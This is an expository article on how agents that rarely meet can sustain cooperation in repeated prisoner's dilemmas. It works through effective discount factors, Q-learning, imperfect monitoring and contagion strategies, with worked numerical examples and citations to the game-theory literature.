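# Learning to cooperate when agents rarely meet

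## The game, the folk theorem and what it means to meet rarely

Game theory and the study of learning systems both examine how agents who rarely meet can cooperate. An agent is anything that chooses actions and receives payoffs from them, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a program. Two agents who deal with each other every day can deter each other from cheating, because either can respond to cheating today by cheating tomorrow. If they seldom meet, this threat is weaker, and agents that learn by trial and error have few chances to discover that cooperation benefits them. Large markets, road traffic and networks of trading software are all settings where the same agents seldom meet.

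### One round

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners that gave the game its name, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. The payoffs below come from Robert Axelrod's 1984 book on the evolution of cooperation. The first number in each cell goes to the row player.

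| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs are T, the temptation to defect against a cooperator (5); R, the reward for mutual cooperation (3); P, the punishment for mutual defection (1); and S, the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector (0). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting earns more whether the other player cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0), so two players who both defect for this reason get 1 each when they could have had 3. Most authors also require 2R > T + S (here 6 > 5), so that two players can't earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

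Work on reputation usually uses a simpler related game, the donation game, in which a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. If both players are donors at once, the payoffs are T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c; in other versions, chance picks one donor and one recipient each round. Defecting saves exactly c whatever the other player does. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) gives this as the reason for choosing the game, because in a less regular one it would be hard to separate the effects of reputation from those of uneven payoffs. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) points out that average earnings as a share of the maximum equal the rate of cooperation, which also makes results easy to read. This doesn't hold for the matrix above, where a cooperator and a defector together average 2.5, three quarters of the way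 from 1 to 3, although only one of the two cooperates.

The drawback of this simplicity is that all donation games satisfy R + P = S + T, which few prisoner's dilemmas do. Hübner, Schmid and colleagues (2025) proved in *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas* that some simple reputation-based strategies are stable in the donation game but stop being stable when the payoffs change slightly.

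### Many rounds

Suppose two players know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, their choices cannot affect any later round, so both defect. Since both can foresee this, they know that nothing they do in the ninth round will change the tenth, so they defect in the ninth too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Permanent defection is then the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

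Cooperation requires a game with no fixed last round. After each round, play continues with probability δ, the discount factor. δ can instead describe players who are certain to continue but care less about later payoffs, and the calculations are the same. If δ is the probability of continuing, a pair can expect to play 1/(1 − δ) rounds in total, which is two when δ is 1/2 and ten when it is 0.9.

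The bluntest way to use that future is grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for ever. Against a partner who follows this rule, a player who always cooperates collects

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ),

while a player who defects now collects T once and P ever after:

T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). This threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2 for the matrix above and c/b for the donation game. At δ = 0.9, cooperating yields 30 and defecting yields 14. At δ = 0.25, cooperating yields 4 and defecting yields about 5.3. The threat is also credible, because once both players are defecting, neither gains by cooperating alone.

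No strategy lowers the threshold for cooperation in every round, because a player who always defects gets at least P each round. Players who accept a lower average payoff can sustain an agreement at a lower δ. If they take turns, with one cooperating while the other defects, the threat of permanent defection is enough to sustain the pattern in this matrix when δ is at least 1/4, but they average 2.5 a round.

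Tit-for-tat is a gentler rule that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It won both of Axelrod's computer tournaments in the early 1980s, but it requires more patient players than grim trigger does. A player facing it can defect once, gaining 2, then cooperate and take the sucker's payoff in the next round, losing 3, before mutual cooperation resumes. This is unprofitable only if 3δ ≥ 2, so the threshold rises to 2/3. Both rules are vulnerable to mistakes. Under grim trigger, one slip ends cooperation for good. Two tit-for-tat players who occasionally slip retaliate in turn for long runs, and over a long game their average payoff drops to (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.25, the same as if each had chosen every move by tossing a coin.

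The general result is the folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a version for two players. If the players are patient enough, an equilibrium can give them any pair of average payoffs that the game can produce, as long as each player gets more than the lowest average the other can force on it (here, 1 a round). The players could cooperate in every round, for example, or they could cooperate in half the rounds while one exploits the other in the rest, for averages of 4 and 1.5.

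The folk theorem describes which outcomes can be sustained. It covers so many that it predicts almost nothing, and it doesn't explain how players would reach any of them. Permanent defection remains an equilibrium at every δ, however patient the players are. The theory does give a firm lower limit on the δ needed for cooperation, and the change at that limit can be abrupt. Fudenberg and Maskin describe one prisoner's dilemma in which defection is the only equilibrium at any δ below 1/2, while at 1/2 many others appear. If meetings become so rare that δ falls below such a limit, the equilibria that supported cooperation no longer exist.

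### Four kinds of rarity

People speak of sparse interaction in at least four situations, and a remedy for one may be useless in another.

Some pairs, such as a traveller and a taxi driver, play only a few rounds in total. If both players know the number of rounds, the backward argument from the last round applies. If they do not, δ is low. Better memory or identification does not help them, because their shared future is short.

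Two firms that bid against each other once every five years may be quite sure to keep meeting for a long time. But if they discount by calendar time, they discount the payoff from the next meeting by five years, so it carries less weight in today's decision. The effective discount factor measures that weight. If the firms cared only about the number of meetings and not their dates, they would treat this case like daily play.

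When N agents are paired at random each round, two given agents meet with probability 1/(N − 1), so in a group of 101 they meet about one round in a hundred, although each of them plays in every round. Hübner and colleagues distinguish the chance that play in the population continues from the chance that a given pair meets again. Their model selects a single pair at random each round. With 50 agents and a 0.99 chance of another round, two agents who have just met will meet again with a probability of only about 0.07. *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (2012) assumes an infinite population, in which no pair ever meets twice, to rule out retaliation between partners.

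Finally, agents may meet often without knowing it. Two marketplace accounts that change their names each week could trade every day without either learning whom it is dealing with. Even if such agents will keep meeting for a long time, they cannot single out a defector for punishment. They can only punish indiscriminately, as in the contagion strategy, where an agent defects against everyone after suffering one defection.

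### Who reacts to what

Grim trigger and tit-for-tat are forms of direct reciprocity, in which Alice treats Bob according to how he has treated her. She must recognise Bob and remember their last encounter. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* identifies this as a problem even in medium-sized populations, where memory is limited and misperceptions accumulate. Under indirect reciprocity, Alice treats Bob according to how he has treated Charlie and everyone else, so she need not have met him before or ever meet him again. She does need an assessment rule, which turns what Bob did into a judgement of him, and a second rule for acting on that judgement.

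The gain can be large. In the donation game, Hübner and colleagues put the minimum chance of a pair meeting again that can sustain cooperation at c/b for direct reciprocity and, if observers make no mistakes, at c/(b + (n − 2)(b − c)) for indirect reciprocity among n agents. With b = 3, c = 1 and the population of 50 just described, the minimum is 1/3 for direct reciprocity, far above the actual chance of 0.07, but only 1/99 for indirect reciprocity. This population can therefore sustain cooperation through reputation, though not through personal grudges, provided accurate news of each defection reaches everybody.

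That proviso is about monitoring. Under private monitoring, only the two players see what happened between them, so a cheat's next partner won't know about the cheating unless victims talk or someone keeps a record. Under public monitoring, everyone sees it. Many real cases lie in between, with some observers, some delay and some error. The terms are easy to confuse across literatures, because writers on reputation use "private information" for a different case, in which everyone watches but each observer forms its own opinion and the opinions may conflict.

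### Learning by trial and error

Nothing so far requires anyone to learn. The players in the theorems know the payoffs and choose the best reply. Most of the simulated agents in this field start out ignorant, and the commonest way of letting them improve is Q-learning. The learner keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each action a in each situation s. The number is a running estimate of the total discounted payoff that follows from taking that action there. After receiving a payoff r and finding itself in a new situation s′, the learner adjusts the entry it has just used:

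Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + δ · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ].

The term in brackets is the gap between what the learner has just seen and what it expected, and the learning rate, α, sets how much of that gap it closes. The learner usually takes the action with the higher number, but with a small probability ε it takes the other one to explore. The "situation" is whatever the designer lets the learner see. This choice matters a lot, and the options include the last round with this partner, the partner's reputation, and nothing at all.

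Two learners that defect against each other tend to keep defecting. Suppose δ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and every entry in their tables is 10, the value of permanent defection (1/(1 − 0.9)). If one learner explores by cooperating, it receives 0, expects 0.9 × 10 = 9 from then on, and lowers its estimate for cooperating from 10 to 9.9. If it had defected, its estimate for defecting would have stayed at 10. The learner now rates cooperating below defecting, which is correct given its partner's behaviour. The two experience mutual cooperation only if both explore in the same round. With ε = 0.1, that happens in one meeting out of a hundred, or once in 10,000 rounds if the pair meets one round in a hundred.

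Q-learning was also developed for problems in which the environment doesn't change, whereas another learner changes its behaviour as it learns, as *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Usui and Ueda, 2021) notes. The paper works out which strategies two learners can both settle on if they see only the previous round and take turns finding the best reply to each other. Of the sixteen deterministic strategies, three qualify. Always defecting qualifies at every δ, and grim trigger qualifies when δ > (T − R)/(T − P). Win-stay, lose-shift, which means cooperating if both players did the same thing last time and defecting otherwise, requires δ > (T − R)/(R − P). For the matrix above that ratio is 1, which no discount factor exceeds, so only grim trigger and permanent defection are left. Tit-for-tat doesn't qualify because, after a stray defection,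 a player facing it does better by cooperating than by retaliating.

In three studies where learners met in every round, they could escape permanent defection but did not always keep cooperating. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that learners can move from permanent defection to win-stay, lose-shift if their initial estimates are optimistic enough and the learning rate is small. The proof has the two players share a single table of estimates, so each is in effect playing a copy of itself, and it needs payoffs more favourable to cooperation than 5, 3, 1, 0. Learners with no memory of past rounds do worse. In *Learned Collusion* (2023), pairs of simple Q-learners escaped defection fairly often over 10,000 rounds at some settings, but soon returned to it. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*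 (2022) reports cycles between cooperation and defection, with cooperation appearing only where its rewards were large. Retaliation played no part in that cooperation, because the learners had no memory of earlier moves.

### What different studies can settle

A theorem can establish whether a player could gain by deviating once cooperation is in place. Researchers can use simulations to study whether agents would learn to cooperate in the first place, by setting the meeting rate, running the learners and counting how often they cooperate. The results depend on the payoffs, the starting estimates and the exploration rate, so a single simulation is weak evidence about learners in general.

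Laboratory experiments show how people behave, which theory alone can get badly wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in long games of known length behave much as they do in open-ended ones until the last few rounds, although backward induction predicts that they will defect from the start. Language models come to the game with habits acquired from text and training, so experiments with them can show whether they use a partner's history when they get one, but only for the models and instructions tested.

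Only records of systems in use can show whether an arrangement works at scale with real money at stake, but they seldom show what would have happened without it or which strategies produced the results. Bertrand and colleagues cite the German retail petrol market, where pricing software spread after 2017 and profit margins rose only where several competitors had adopted it. That pattern is consistent with programs having learned to cooperate with each other at motorists' expense, but margins alone cannot show how they do it. The stations also face the same few rivals every day, so the case is of little use for understanding rivals who seldom meet.

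## Theory: two agents who recognise each other but meet rarely

Two agents recognise each other, remember all their past meetings and see exactly what the other did. The only change from the standard repeated game is that they meet with probability p in each round. In the other rounds they play other agents or sit idle, and what happens then doesn't affect how they treat each other. Grim trigger still gives each of them a reason to cooperate, but a defector is now punished only when the two next meet, which may be many rounds later.

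### What the next meeting is worth

Suppose the two have just met. With probability p they meet again one round later, and a payoff received then has weight δ. With probability (1 − p)p they miss each other once and meet two rounds later, when the weight is δ². With probability (1 − p)²p the gap is three rounds, and so on. Adding these up gives the value today of one unit of payoff at the next meeting:

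D = pδ + (1 − p)pδ² + (1 − p)²pδ³ + …

Each term is (1 − p)δ times the one before it, so the series sums to

D = pδ / (1 − (1 − p)δ).

D is the effective discount factor. If the pair meets in every round, p = 1 and D = δ. The wait until the next meeting has the same probability distribution after every meeting, so the meetings form an ordinary repeated game with D in place of δ, and the known thresholds for such games apply. The formula also gives the 0.07 chance of a second meeting in the 50-agent model of Hübner and colleagues, where one of the 1,225 pairs plays each round.

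It is often easier to count meetings. The pair meets in each future round with probability p, so the expected number of future meetings, each discounted by how far off it is, comes to

M = pδ + pδ² + pδ³ + … = pδ / (1 − δ).

A player who defects against grim trigger gains T − R once and then gets P instead of R at every later meeting. Cooperation that the pair enforces alone therefore needs

(T − R) ≤ (R − P) × pδ / (1 − δ).

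With the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, both brackets equal 2, so M, the discounted number of future meetings, must be at least 1. In terms of D, the condition is D ≥ 1/2, the same threshold as for a pair that meets in every round. An agent with many partners makes this comparison separately for each of them. Cheating all of them multiplies the gain and the loss by the same number, so it is no more attractive than cheating one.

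### Twenty agents

Suppose 20 agents pair off at random in every round, so each meets a given partner with probability 1/19. At δ = 0.9, a fixed pair would easily sustain cooperation, but here D = 0.9/(19 − 16.2), or about 0.32, well below the 0.5 needed. M is about 0.47, so a defector who gains 2 now loses only about 0.95 later.

To bring M up to 1, δ/(1 − δ) must reach 19, which happens at δ = 0.95. Play then lasts 20 rounds on average, counting the present one, and there are 20 agents. This is no accident of the number chosen. With N agents the condition is δ/(1 − δ) ≥ N − 1, and adding 1 to both sides turns it into

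1/(1 − δ) ≥ N.

The left side is the expected number of rounds, so with these payoffs the required horizon equals the number of agents. A hundred agents need δ = 0.99 and a thousand need 0.999. The two are equal only because T − R equals R − P here. For other payoffs the horizon is 1 + (N − 1)(T − R)/(R − P), which still grows linearly with the population. In a donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and 20 agents, it is 10.5 rounds.

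The folk theorem can obscure this because it fixes the number of players and then makes them as patient as necessary. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of this literature, recommends letting N and δ vary together, so that players can be patient in absolute terms without being patient relative to the size of their society. The relevant quantity is (1 − δ)N. In the example above, pairs can enforce cooperation on their own only if (1 − δ)N is at most 1. Where pairs cannot do this, a cheat may still fear losing several relationships at once. *Social Capital and Social Quilts* (Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan, 2012) studies this case for neighbours who exchange favours.

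The figure of 0.95 assumes that meetings fall at random. If the 20 agents followed a fixed rota instead, each pair would meet every 19 rounds, and the effective discount factor would be δ¹⁹. At δ = 0.9 that is 0.14, less than half the value under random matching, although the average wait is the same. Random matching gives a higher value because it sometimes brings partners back together quickly, and these early meetings are discounted so much less than late ones that they more than make up for the long gaps. On the rota, cooperation requires δ to reach 0.964, a horizon of about 28 rounds. The average time between meetings is therefore not enough to tell whether a pair can cooperate.

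The figure also applies only to cooperation at every meeting. Taking turns needs an effective discount factor of only 1/4, which the 20 agents exceed at δ = 0.9, so a pair that cannot cooperate every time could still alternate. This is hard for agents who meet once in 19 rounds, since both must remember whose turn it is and one of them has to go first. Tit-for-tat, which forgives a defection once the other agent cooperates again, has a higher threshold of 2/3. Because the 20 agents meet so rarely, they would need δ of about 0.974 to reach it, a horizon of 39 rounds.

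### Whether cooperation is a good bet

So far, we have assumed that the player is sure the partner is playing grim trigger. At the threshold, this player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so any suspicion that the partner will defect anyway makes defecting the better choice. Game theorists use a stricter test, risk dominance, to see how suspicious a player can be and still do at least as well by cooperating.

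Limit both players to two strategies, grim trigger and always defecting. If the partner plays grim trigger, a player who does the same earns R at this meeting and at M later ones, while a defector earns T now and P afterwards. Grim trigger comes out ahead by (R − P)M − (T − R). If the partner always defects, grim trigger gets S at the first meeting and P from then on, so it falls behind by P − S. Now suppose the partner is equally likely to be of either type. Grim trigger is the better bet if the possible gain is at least as large as the possible loss:

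(R − P)M − (T − R) ≥ P − S.

For a fixed pair, where M = δ/(1 − δ), this rearranges to

δ ≥ 1 − (R − P)/(T − S).

With the usual payoffs, the threshold for D is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6, compared with 0.5 for equilibrium. With 20 agents, reaching D = 0.6 (equivalently, M = 1.5) requires δ of about 0.966. The table lists this threshold with the others.

| | Effective discount factor needed | δ for a pair among 20 agents | Expected rounds needed |
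|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 0.25 | 0.864 | 7.3 |
| Grim trigger is an equilibrium | 0.5 | 0.95 | 20 |
| Grim trigger is risk dominant | 0.6 | 0.966 | 29.5 |
| Tit-for-tat is an equilibrium | 0.667 | 0.974 | 39 |

Raising δ from 0.95 to 0.966 lengthens the required horizon by almost half. The sucker's payoff S affects the risk dominance threshold but not the equilibrium condition, since nobody cheats in equilibrium. If S falls from 0 to −5 while the other payoffs stay the same, the equilibrium threshold for the 20 agents remains 0.95. The risk dominance threshold for D rises to 0.8, which requires a δ of about 0.987 and a horizon of 77 rounds.

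Spagnolo and Blonski, in *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, criticise standard models of collusion and informal contracts for leaving this payoff out. The test above compares always defecting with only one cooperative strategy, but they find that over a significant part of the range of payoffs and discount factors, always defecting risk-dominates every equilibrium that supports cooperation. The test also assumes, perhaps arbitrarily, that the other player is equally likely to use either strategy. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, started instead from axioms about how players choose among equilibria, and also derived a single critical discount factor strictly above the standard one. Their experiment with people supported this threshold. A wider survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely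 Repeated Games*, likewise found high cooperation only where cooperating was worthwhile despite considerable doubt about the other player.

### Why learners need the wider margin

The even odds are only one point on a scale. Let x be the probability that the partner plays grim trigger. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, and provided M is above 1/2, cooperating is the better bet when

x ≥ 1/(2M − 1).

In a fixed pair at δ = 0.95, M = 19, so a player should cooperate even if it thinks there is only a 3% chance that its partner is a cooperator. Among the 20 agents at the same δ, M = 1, and the player has to be certain that its partner is a cooperator. With 20 agents, the required probability falls to 42% at δ = 0.97 and 11% at δ = 0.99.

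A theorem can assume that a player knows its partner will cooperate, but a learner has to judge this from experience, which depends on what its partner does early on. If most partners start by defecting, the learner gives up on cooperation before it has seen the long run of mutual cooperation that would have made the risk worthwhile. Exploration can also end cooperation later. When two cooperating learners each switch to the other action 5% of the time, about one meeting in ten contains a stray defection, and under grim trigger one is enough to end cooperation. A condition for cooperation that only just holds without exploration therefore fails when learners explore.

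The replicator dynamics of evolutionary game theory offer a way to picture the margin. In a large population, a share x plays grim trigger, the others always defect, and whichever strategy earns more becomes more common. If x starts above 1/(2M − 1), grim trigger spreads until everyone plays it, and if x starts below, it dies out. At δ = 0.97, the starting points that lead to defection, called its basin of attraction, cover under 2% of the range of x for a fixed pair and 42% for a pair among the 20 agents. Cooperation is an equilibrium in both cases, but a population that starts in a random state is far more likely to end in defection in the second.

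Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used these dynamics, with noise added, to build a predictor of cooperation between Q-learners, and it worked well in simulations. One would expect a connection because similar equations approximately describe some Q-learners, but those learners have no memory of the previous round, while Schaefer's do. Schaefer presents the link as a useful but unproven regularity. The simulated learners also met in every round, so replacing the ordinary discount factor with D or M is an extrapolation.

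How far that extrapolation holds depends on how the learner is programmed. A Q-learner discounts the value of the next situation in its table. If it keeps a separate table for each partner and updates it only when they meet, the next situation is the next meeting, and the standard rule multiplies its value by δ whether the wait was one round or fifty. The learner then behaves as if it met the partner every round, and meeting rarely only gives it less practice. To account for the wait, the programmer has to multiply by δ once for each round that has passed, which gives D on average. If the learner instead keeps one table for all partners, the next situation it sees usually involves someone else, so the value it attaches to cooperating with one partner depends mostly on how other partners behave. Two simulations with the same δ and the same meeting rate can therefore give their learners very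 different incentives.

### When slower play helps

When players observe each other's actions exactly, a longer wait between moves can only weaken the threat of punishment. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) showed that this no longer holds when observation is noisy. The paper separates three changes that theorists had tended to treat as one: a lower interest rate, a shorter period during which actions stay fixed, and a shorter delay before players learn what has happened. All three have the same effect if monitoring is perfect. If it is imperfect, a lower interest rate still helps cooperation, but shorter periods and shorter delays can make cooperation harder.

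A small example shows why. Two partners run a shop, and each day both decide whether to work (cooperate) or shirk (defect), with the usual payoffs on average. Neither sees what the other does, only the takings, which are poor on 20% of days if both work and on 35% if one shirks. Poor takings don't reveal who shirked, so the only punishment is to end the partnership, after which both get 1 a day for ever. They can soften this by ending it only with some probability after a poor day.

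Honest partners also have poor days, so they sometimes suffer the punishment. How much they suffer depends on L, the probability of triggering it when one partner shirks divided by the probability when both work. To remove the gain from shirking, which is T − R, the threat must cost honest partners (T − R)/(L − 1) a day on average. The best they can hope for is therefore

R − (T − R)/(L − 1).

Here L = 0.35/0.20 = 1.75, and the formula gives 3 − 2/0.75 ≈ 0.33. This is less than the 1 the agents would get by always shirking, so the scheme fails however patient they are.

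Now suppose each partner commits to working or shirking for two days at a time, and they consider ending the partnership only if both days were poor. Two honest partners have two poor days with probability 0.2² = 0.04. If one shirks, the probability is 0.35² = 0.1225. L rises to 3.06 and the average payoff to about 2.03, so the partnership is worth keeping. The partners need a daily discount factor of about 0.98 for the threat of ending it to deter shirking.

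Partners who choose their effort each day can't get this benefit by agreeing to judge each other every second day. If the first day's takings are good, the agreement rules out punishment at the end of the second, so both will shirk that day. The scheme works only if the partners don't know how they are doing while they can still change their effort. Partners who choose daily but see the takings only at the end of every second day can do nearly as well as those who commit for two days, averaging about 1.67 if they are patient enough.

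The benefit disappears if the periods get too long. At a daily δ of 0.98, a payoff 35 days away has a weight of 0.49, below the 0.5 that cooperation needs even with full observation. For these partners, a two-day period is long enough to support cooperation, but a one-day period is too short and a 35-day period is too long.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz took the case for slowness furthest in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (2007). They studied two firms that sell the same good and watch a noisy market price. If the noise arrives continuously and the firms can respond to it quickly, they cannot collude, even if they are allowed to treat each other unequally or pay each other compensation. Because each firm can react to the latest news, the scheme loses whatever deterrence it had built up, as it does when shop partners see the first day's takings.

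### Which effect wins

A general answer has to compare the cost of waiting with the information gained. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring Versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved a bound that does this for any equilibrium, whether the players' information is public or private:

gain from deviating ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs ).

Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the probabilities of the signals players see. For a signal that reports a player's action correctly with probability π, it equals (2π − 1)²/(π(1 − π)), which is about 7 when π = 0.9, 0.17 when π = 0.6 and zero for a coin toss (π = 0.5). Payoff variance matters because players can be rewarded or punished only if their payoffs vary. If detectability is very small compared with 1 − δ, cooperation is impossible. If it is very large by comparison, almost any outcome better than permanent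 defection is possible, at least when everyone sees the same signals, there is a separate signal about each player, and no signal is too rare.

For a pair that meets rarely, D takes the place of δ, and D/(1 − D) is M, the expected number of future meetings. Halving the meeting rate halves M but leaves detectability unchanged, because each meeting still yields one observation and the rounds in between yield none. Agents who meet rarely at random therefore have the full disadvantage of waiting and none of the benefit that the shop partners got. Sugaya and Wolitzky work through a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 2, 1, 0 and −1, in which grim trigger with exact observation again needs M = 1. If signals are right 60% of the time and δ = 0.95, their inequality limits mutual cooperation by a fixed pair to at most 89% of rounds. With M = 1, as for a pair among 20 agents, the limit is 29% of meetings.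 The true maximum may be lower in both cases.

Longer periods help only if evidence about an action keeps coming in while the action stands, as when a buyer chooses a supplier once a year and uses its parts every day. Doubling the contract length roughly halves δ/(1 − δ) but roughly doubles the detectability of poor workmanship, as long as each day's evidence is weak. Their product barely changes, so the bound doesn't show which contract is better. Sugaya and Wolitzky call this an edge case between their two results, and the outcome depends on details such as whether the signals show who was at fault. The gap between the two results is also wide. In their frequent-play version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who want 90% of the full cooperative payoff need detectability to be at least about twice 1 − δ, but the proof that they can get it requires detectability of about 340 times 1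 − δ.

Noise also makes it a problem that agents who meet rarely may have only a rough idea of p and hence of D. With exact observation this hardly matters, because grim trigger remains an equilibrium at every D above its threshold, and a player needs to know only that D is high enough. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) examines which outcomes are possible in general if the same strategies must remain an equilibrium at all sufficiently high discount factors. Under perfect monitoring, a large set of outcomes is. The requirement becomes more restrictive as monitoring gets worse, because cooperation then relies more on players who randomise. A player randomises willingly only if its options are worth exactly the same, and a small change in the discount factor upsets that balance. When each player has only its own noisy view of what the other did, permanent defection is the only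 outcome that meets the requirement in the prisoner's dilemma.

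## Theory: agents who cannot recognise their partners

Suppose now that N agents pair off at random in every round. Each agent sees only what its own partner does and doesn't learn who that partner is, so it can't retaliate against a particular partner. Kandori (1992) nevertheless proved in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* that such a community can sustain cooperation.

His agents follow the contagion strategy: once an agent has been in a meeting where somebody defected, it defects against everyone from the next round on. Its next partner then does the same, so the number of defectors can double every round until no cooperators are left. The first agent to defect gains T − R once, but eventually every partner it meets defects against it.

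### Cheating must not pay, and victims must punish

The threat deters cheating only if the loss from this breakdown outweighs the gain. Pei (2023) notes in *Lecture 16*, a set of course slides on this literature, that for any payoffs and any number of agents, contagion is an equilibrium if agents are patient enough (δ is high enough). But this kind of equilibrium only rules out cheating while everyone cooperates. It doesn't guarantee that victims would carry out the punishment.

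Agents may not want to carry out the threat. An agent that suffers a defection in the first round knows that only one other agent has defected so far. If it starts defecting too, it speeds up the collapse and loses cooperative partners it would otherwise have met, whereas accepting the loss and continuing to cooperate slows the collapse. The threat is credible only if the victim prefers to start defecting.

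Defecting immediately gains a player T − R against a cooperator and P − S against a defector. Kandori's theorem relies on the second gain, because a victim will not risk cooperating with another defector if the sucker's payoff S is bad enough. But when defection has only begun to spread, the victim is unlikely to meet another defector. Its chance of meeting the original one is 1/(N − 1), so P − S has to increase with the group size N. Pei calls the required values implausibly large for large N.

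### The contact rate

To check both conditions, one needs to know how many cooperators a defector can still expect to meet. Camera and Gioffré (2014), in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria*, condense this into one number, the contact rate. With k defectors in the population, it is

φₖ = (1 − δ) · eₖ′ (I − δQ)⁻¹ σ.

Here σ is a column of N numbers whose k-th entry, (N − k)/(N − 1), is the probability that a given defector meets a cooperator this round when there are k defectors. Q is an N × N matrix whose entry in row k and column j is the probability that k defectors this round become j defectors next round. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The row eₖ′ has a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere, so it selects the case that starts with k defectors.

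The inverse is shorthand for a sum over future rounds, I + δQ + δ²Q² + …, so the formula adds up the chances of meeting a cooperator now, next round, the round after and so on, each with its discount. Multiplying by 1 − δ turns the total into an average per round. An agent that starts an outbreak therefore averages

φ₁T + (1 − φ₁)P

a round, compared with R for an agent that keeps cooperating. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, cheating fails to pay when 1 + 4φ₁ ≤ 3, or φ₁ ≤ 1/2.

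### Four agents

With four agents, the whole process fits in a small table.

| Defectors now | Defectors next round | Chance that a defector meets a cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 with probability 1/3, 4 with probability 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |

A lone defector always meets a cooperator, who then defects too. In the next round, the two defectors meet each other with probability 1/3, in which case there are still two defectors. Otherwise each meets one of the remaining cooperators, and everyone defects from then on. Reaching this point takes two and a half rounds on average. The number of defectors reaches three only if someone departs from the strategy.

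Let x be the discounted number of cooperators that a defector will meet when there are two defectors. Then x = 2/3 + (δ/3)x, so x = 2/(3 − δ). The cheat meets one cooperator at once and x more from the next round on, which gives

φ₁ = (1 − δ)(1 + δx) = (1 − δ)(3 + δ)/(3 − δ).

This is at most 1/2 when 2δ² + 3δ − 3 ≥ 0, which holds when δ is at least about 0.69. At δ = 0.7, for example, a cheat averages 2.93 a round, less than the 3 it would have earned by cooperating. A fixed pair needs a δ of only 0.5. By the formula for pairs that meet rarely, four agents who recognise each other need 0.75 if each punishes only the partners who cheated it. Four anonymous agents can therefore cooperate at a lower δ than four who recognise each other, because a cheat among them loses the cooperation of all its partners and not just one.

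We still need to check that victims prefer to punish. Suppose the first victim cooperates once more, in the round after the cheating, before it begins to defect.

- With probability 1/3 it meets the cheat and gets 0 instead of 1. The other two agents cooperate with each other whatever it does, so it has lost 1 for nothing.
- With probability 2/3 it meets a cooperator and gets 3 instead of 5. This partner stays a cooperator, so the next round begins with three defectors instead of four. The victim then has a 1/3 chance of meeting the agent it spared and earning 5 instead of 1, which is worth 4δ/3 today.

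In the second case, not punishing loses 2 and gains at most 4/3, so punishing is better at every δ. The same comparison shows that punishing is better for an agent that believes there are already three defectors, and with four there are no cooperators left to protect. Camera and Gioffré also give a simple condition that guarantees punishment for any δ and any belief: P − S ≥ (N − 2)(R − P). Here it requires P − S to be at least 4, but the actual value is 1, so the condition is much stricter than necessary.

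### Larger groups and wider observation

Camera and Gioffré show that the δ needed to deter cheating rises with the size of the group and with the temptation T − R. Under contagion it rises slowly, because the number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first. The table compares the thresholds for the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0. The contagion figures for larger groups come from tracking the expected spread of defection round by round.

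| Number of agents | δ if they recognise each other and each pair polices itself | δ if they are anonymous and use contagion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.93 |

A thousand agents need about 14 expected rounds of play with contagion and a thousand without it. The 20 agents who could not cooperate in pairs at δ = 0.9 can do so through contagion. With these payoffs, their victims also prefer to punish, because a victim who spares a cooperator loses 2 and gains less than 1.7 in later rounds. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) state in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* that, in general, pairs that police themselves need (1 − δ)N to be small, whereas contagion needs only (1 − δ) log N to be small.

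However, contagion fails in the infinite populations that many models assume, as Pei (2024) points out in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*. A cheat in such a population has no chance of meeting anyone its victim has met or will meet, so the damage never reaches it.

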